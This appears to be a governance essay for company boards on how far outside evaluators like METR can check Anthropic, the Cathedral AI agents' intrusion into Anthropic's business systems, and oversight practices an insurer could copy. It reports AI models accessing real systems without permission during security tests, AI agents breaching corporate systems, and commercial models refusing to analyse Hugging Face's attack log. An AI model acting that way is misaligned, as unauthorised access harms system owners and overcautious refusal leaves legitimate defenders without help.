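In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such close ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

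Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic had published its terms, but the point about revocable access still applies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisor, and the supervisor can order the bank to change. METR can't insist on staying or make Anthropic act on a finding. Its main power is to publish its findings, which bank supervisors seldom do with theirs about a particular bank.

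METR has called its host's evidence "far from adequate", which an assessor that only wanted to keep its access would be unlikely to do. Outside review can also help before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its models had accessed real systems without permission. In August, while gathering records for METR, it found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

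An assessor whose access depends on the company is still independent enough to find faults, and a board should take those findings seriously. The board should be more cautious about a clean verdict from the same assessor, because the company may have set the scope, and an assessor who expects a veto may soften a draft without being asked. The board could reduce the problem by having the assessor report to a committee of directors and barring executives from ending the contract. It could also agree in advance that the assessor may announce publicly if it loses access.

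Laws could strengthen outside checks on AI developers. OpenAI has backed two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. In the EU, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself since August 2026, and a developer can't end the Commission's access to a model by cancelling a contract.

### The break-in at Anthropic

This oversight of models would not necessarily protect a developer's ordinary office software. In October the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, and had reached salary records and internal messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter *AI #192*, called the intruders' access to Anthropic's Slack workplace chat the "scariest hack" of that period.

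Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026), Anthropic said the intruders had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights (the files that make up a trained model), source code or conversations with Claude. It also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

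Cathedral and Anthropic agree that there was an intrusion and disagree mainly about how much it mattered. Cathedral benefits from an alarming account of what its agents can do, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and would have preferred a less alarming one. Anthropic's directors could settle most of the disagreement by asking an outside forensics firm what the intruders opened and what else they could have opened with the same access.

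The Cathedral intrusion is a reason for an AI developer's board to leave time to discuss the suppliers of the company's chat and payroll software. Discussion of what the next model might do can easily take up the whole meeting.

### What other boards could copy

The insurer doesn't need six evaluators at desks in its claims department. It could copy several cheaper practices:

- **Pause when in doubt.** OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The insurer could apply the same rule to the claims agent's power to pay, so that a tired employee doesn't have to justify switching it off.
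- **Report the alerts that staff dismissed.** The quarterly page for the board could list each alert after which the agent kept running, with the reason. OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have appeared on such a list.
- **Include test systems.** An insurer's test copy of its agent may hold real access keys and have weaker controls than the live one.
- **Ask for a redaction statement.** Anyone who reviews the agent should state what management withheld or removed, and whether it affected the conclusions.
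- **Let the board set the dates.** An outside review of an incident should begin with the first warning, not with the first damage.

During the attack, Hugging Face tried to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the safeguards on commercial models blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open model on its own servers. The insurer's CISO should find out before an incident whether the insurer's AI tools will analyse a log full of hostile messages.

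The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of CISOs reviewed, describes the incident for companies that use agents. It came out on 27 July, a month before OpenAI's technical report, so a board that relied on it should check whether its advice takes account of the alerts in June and early July.
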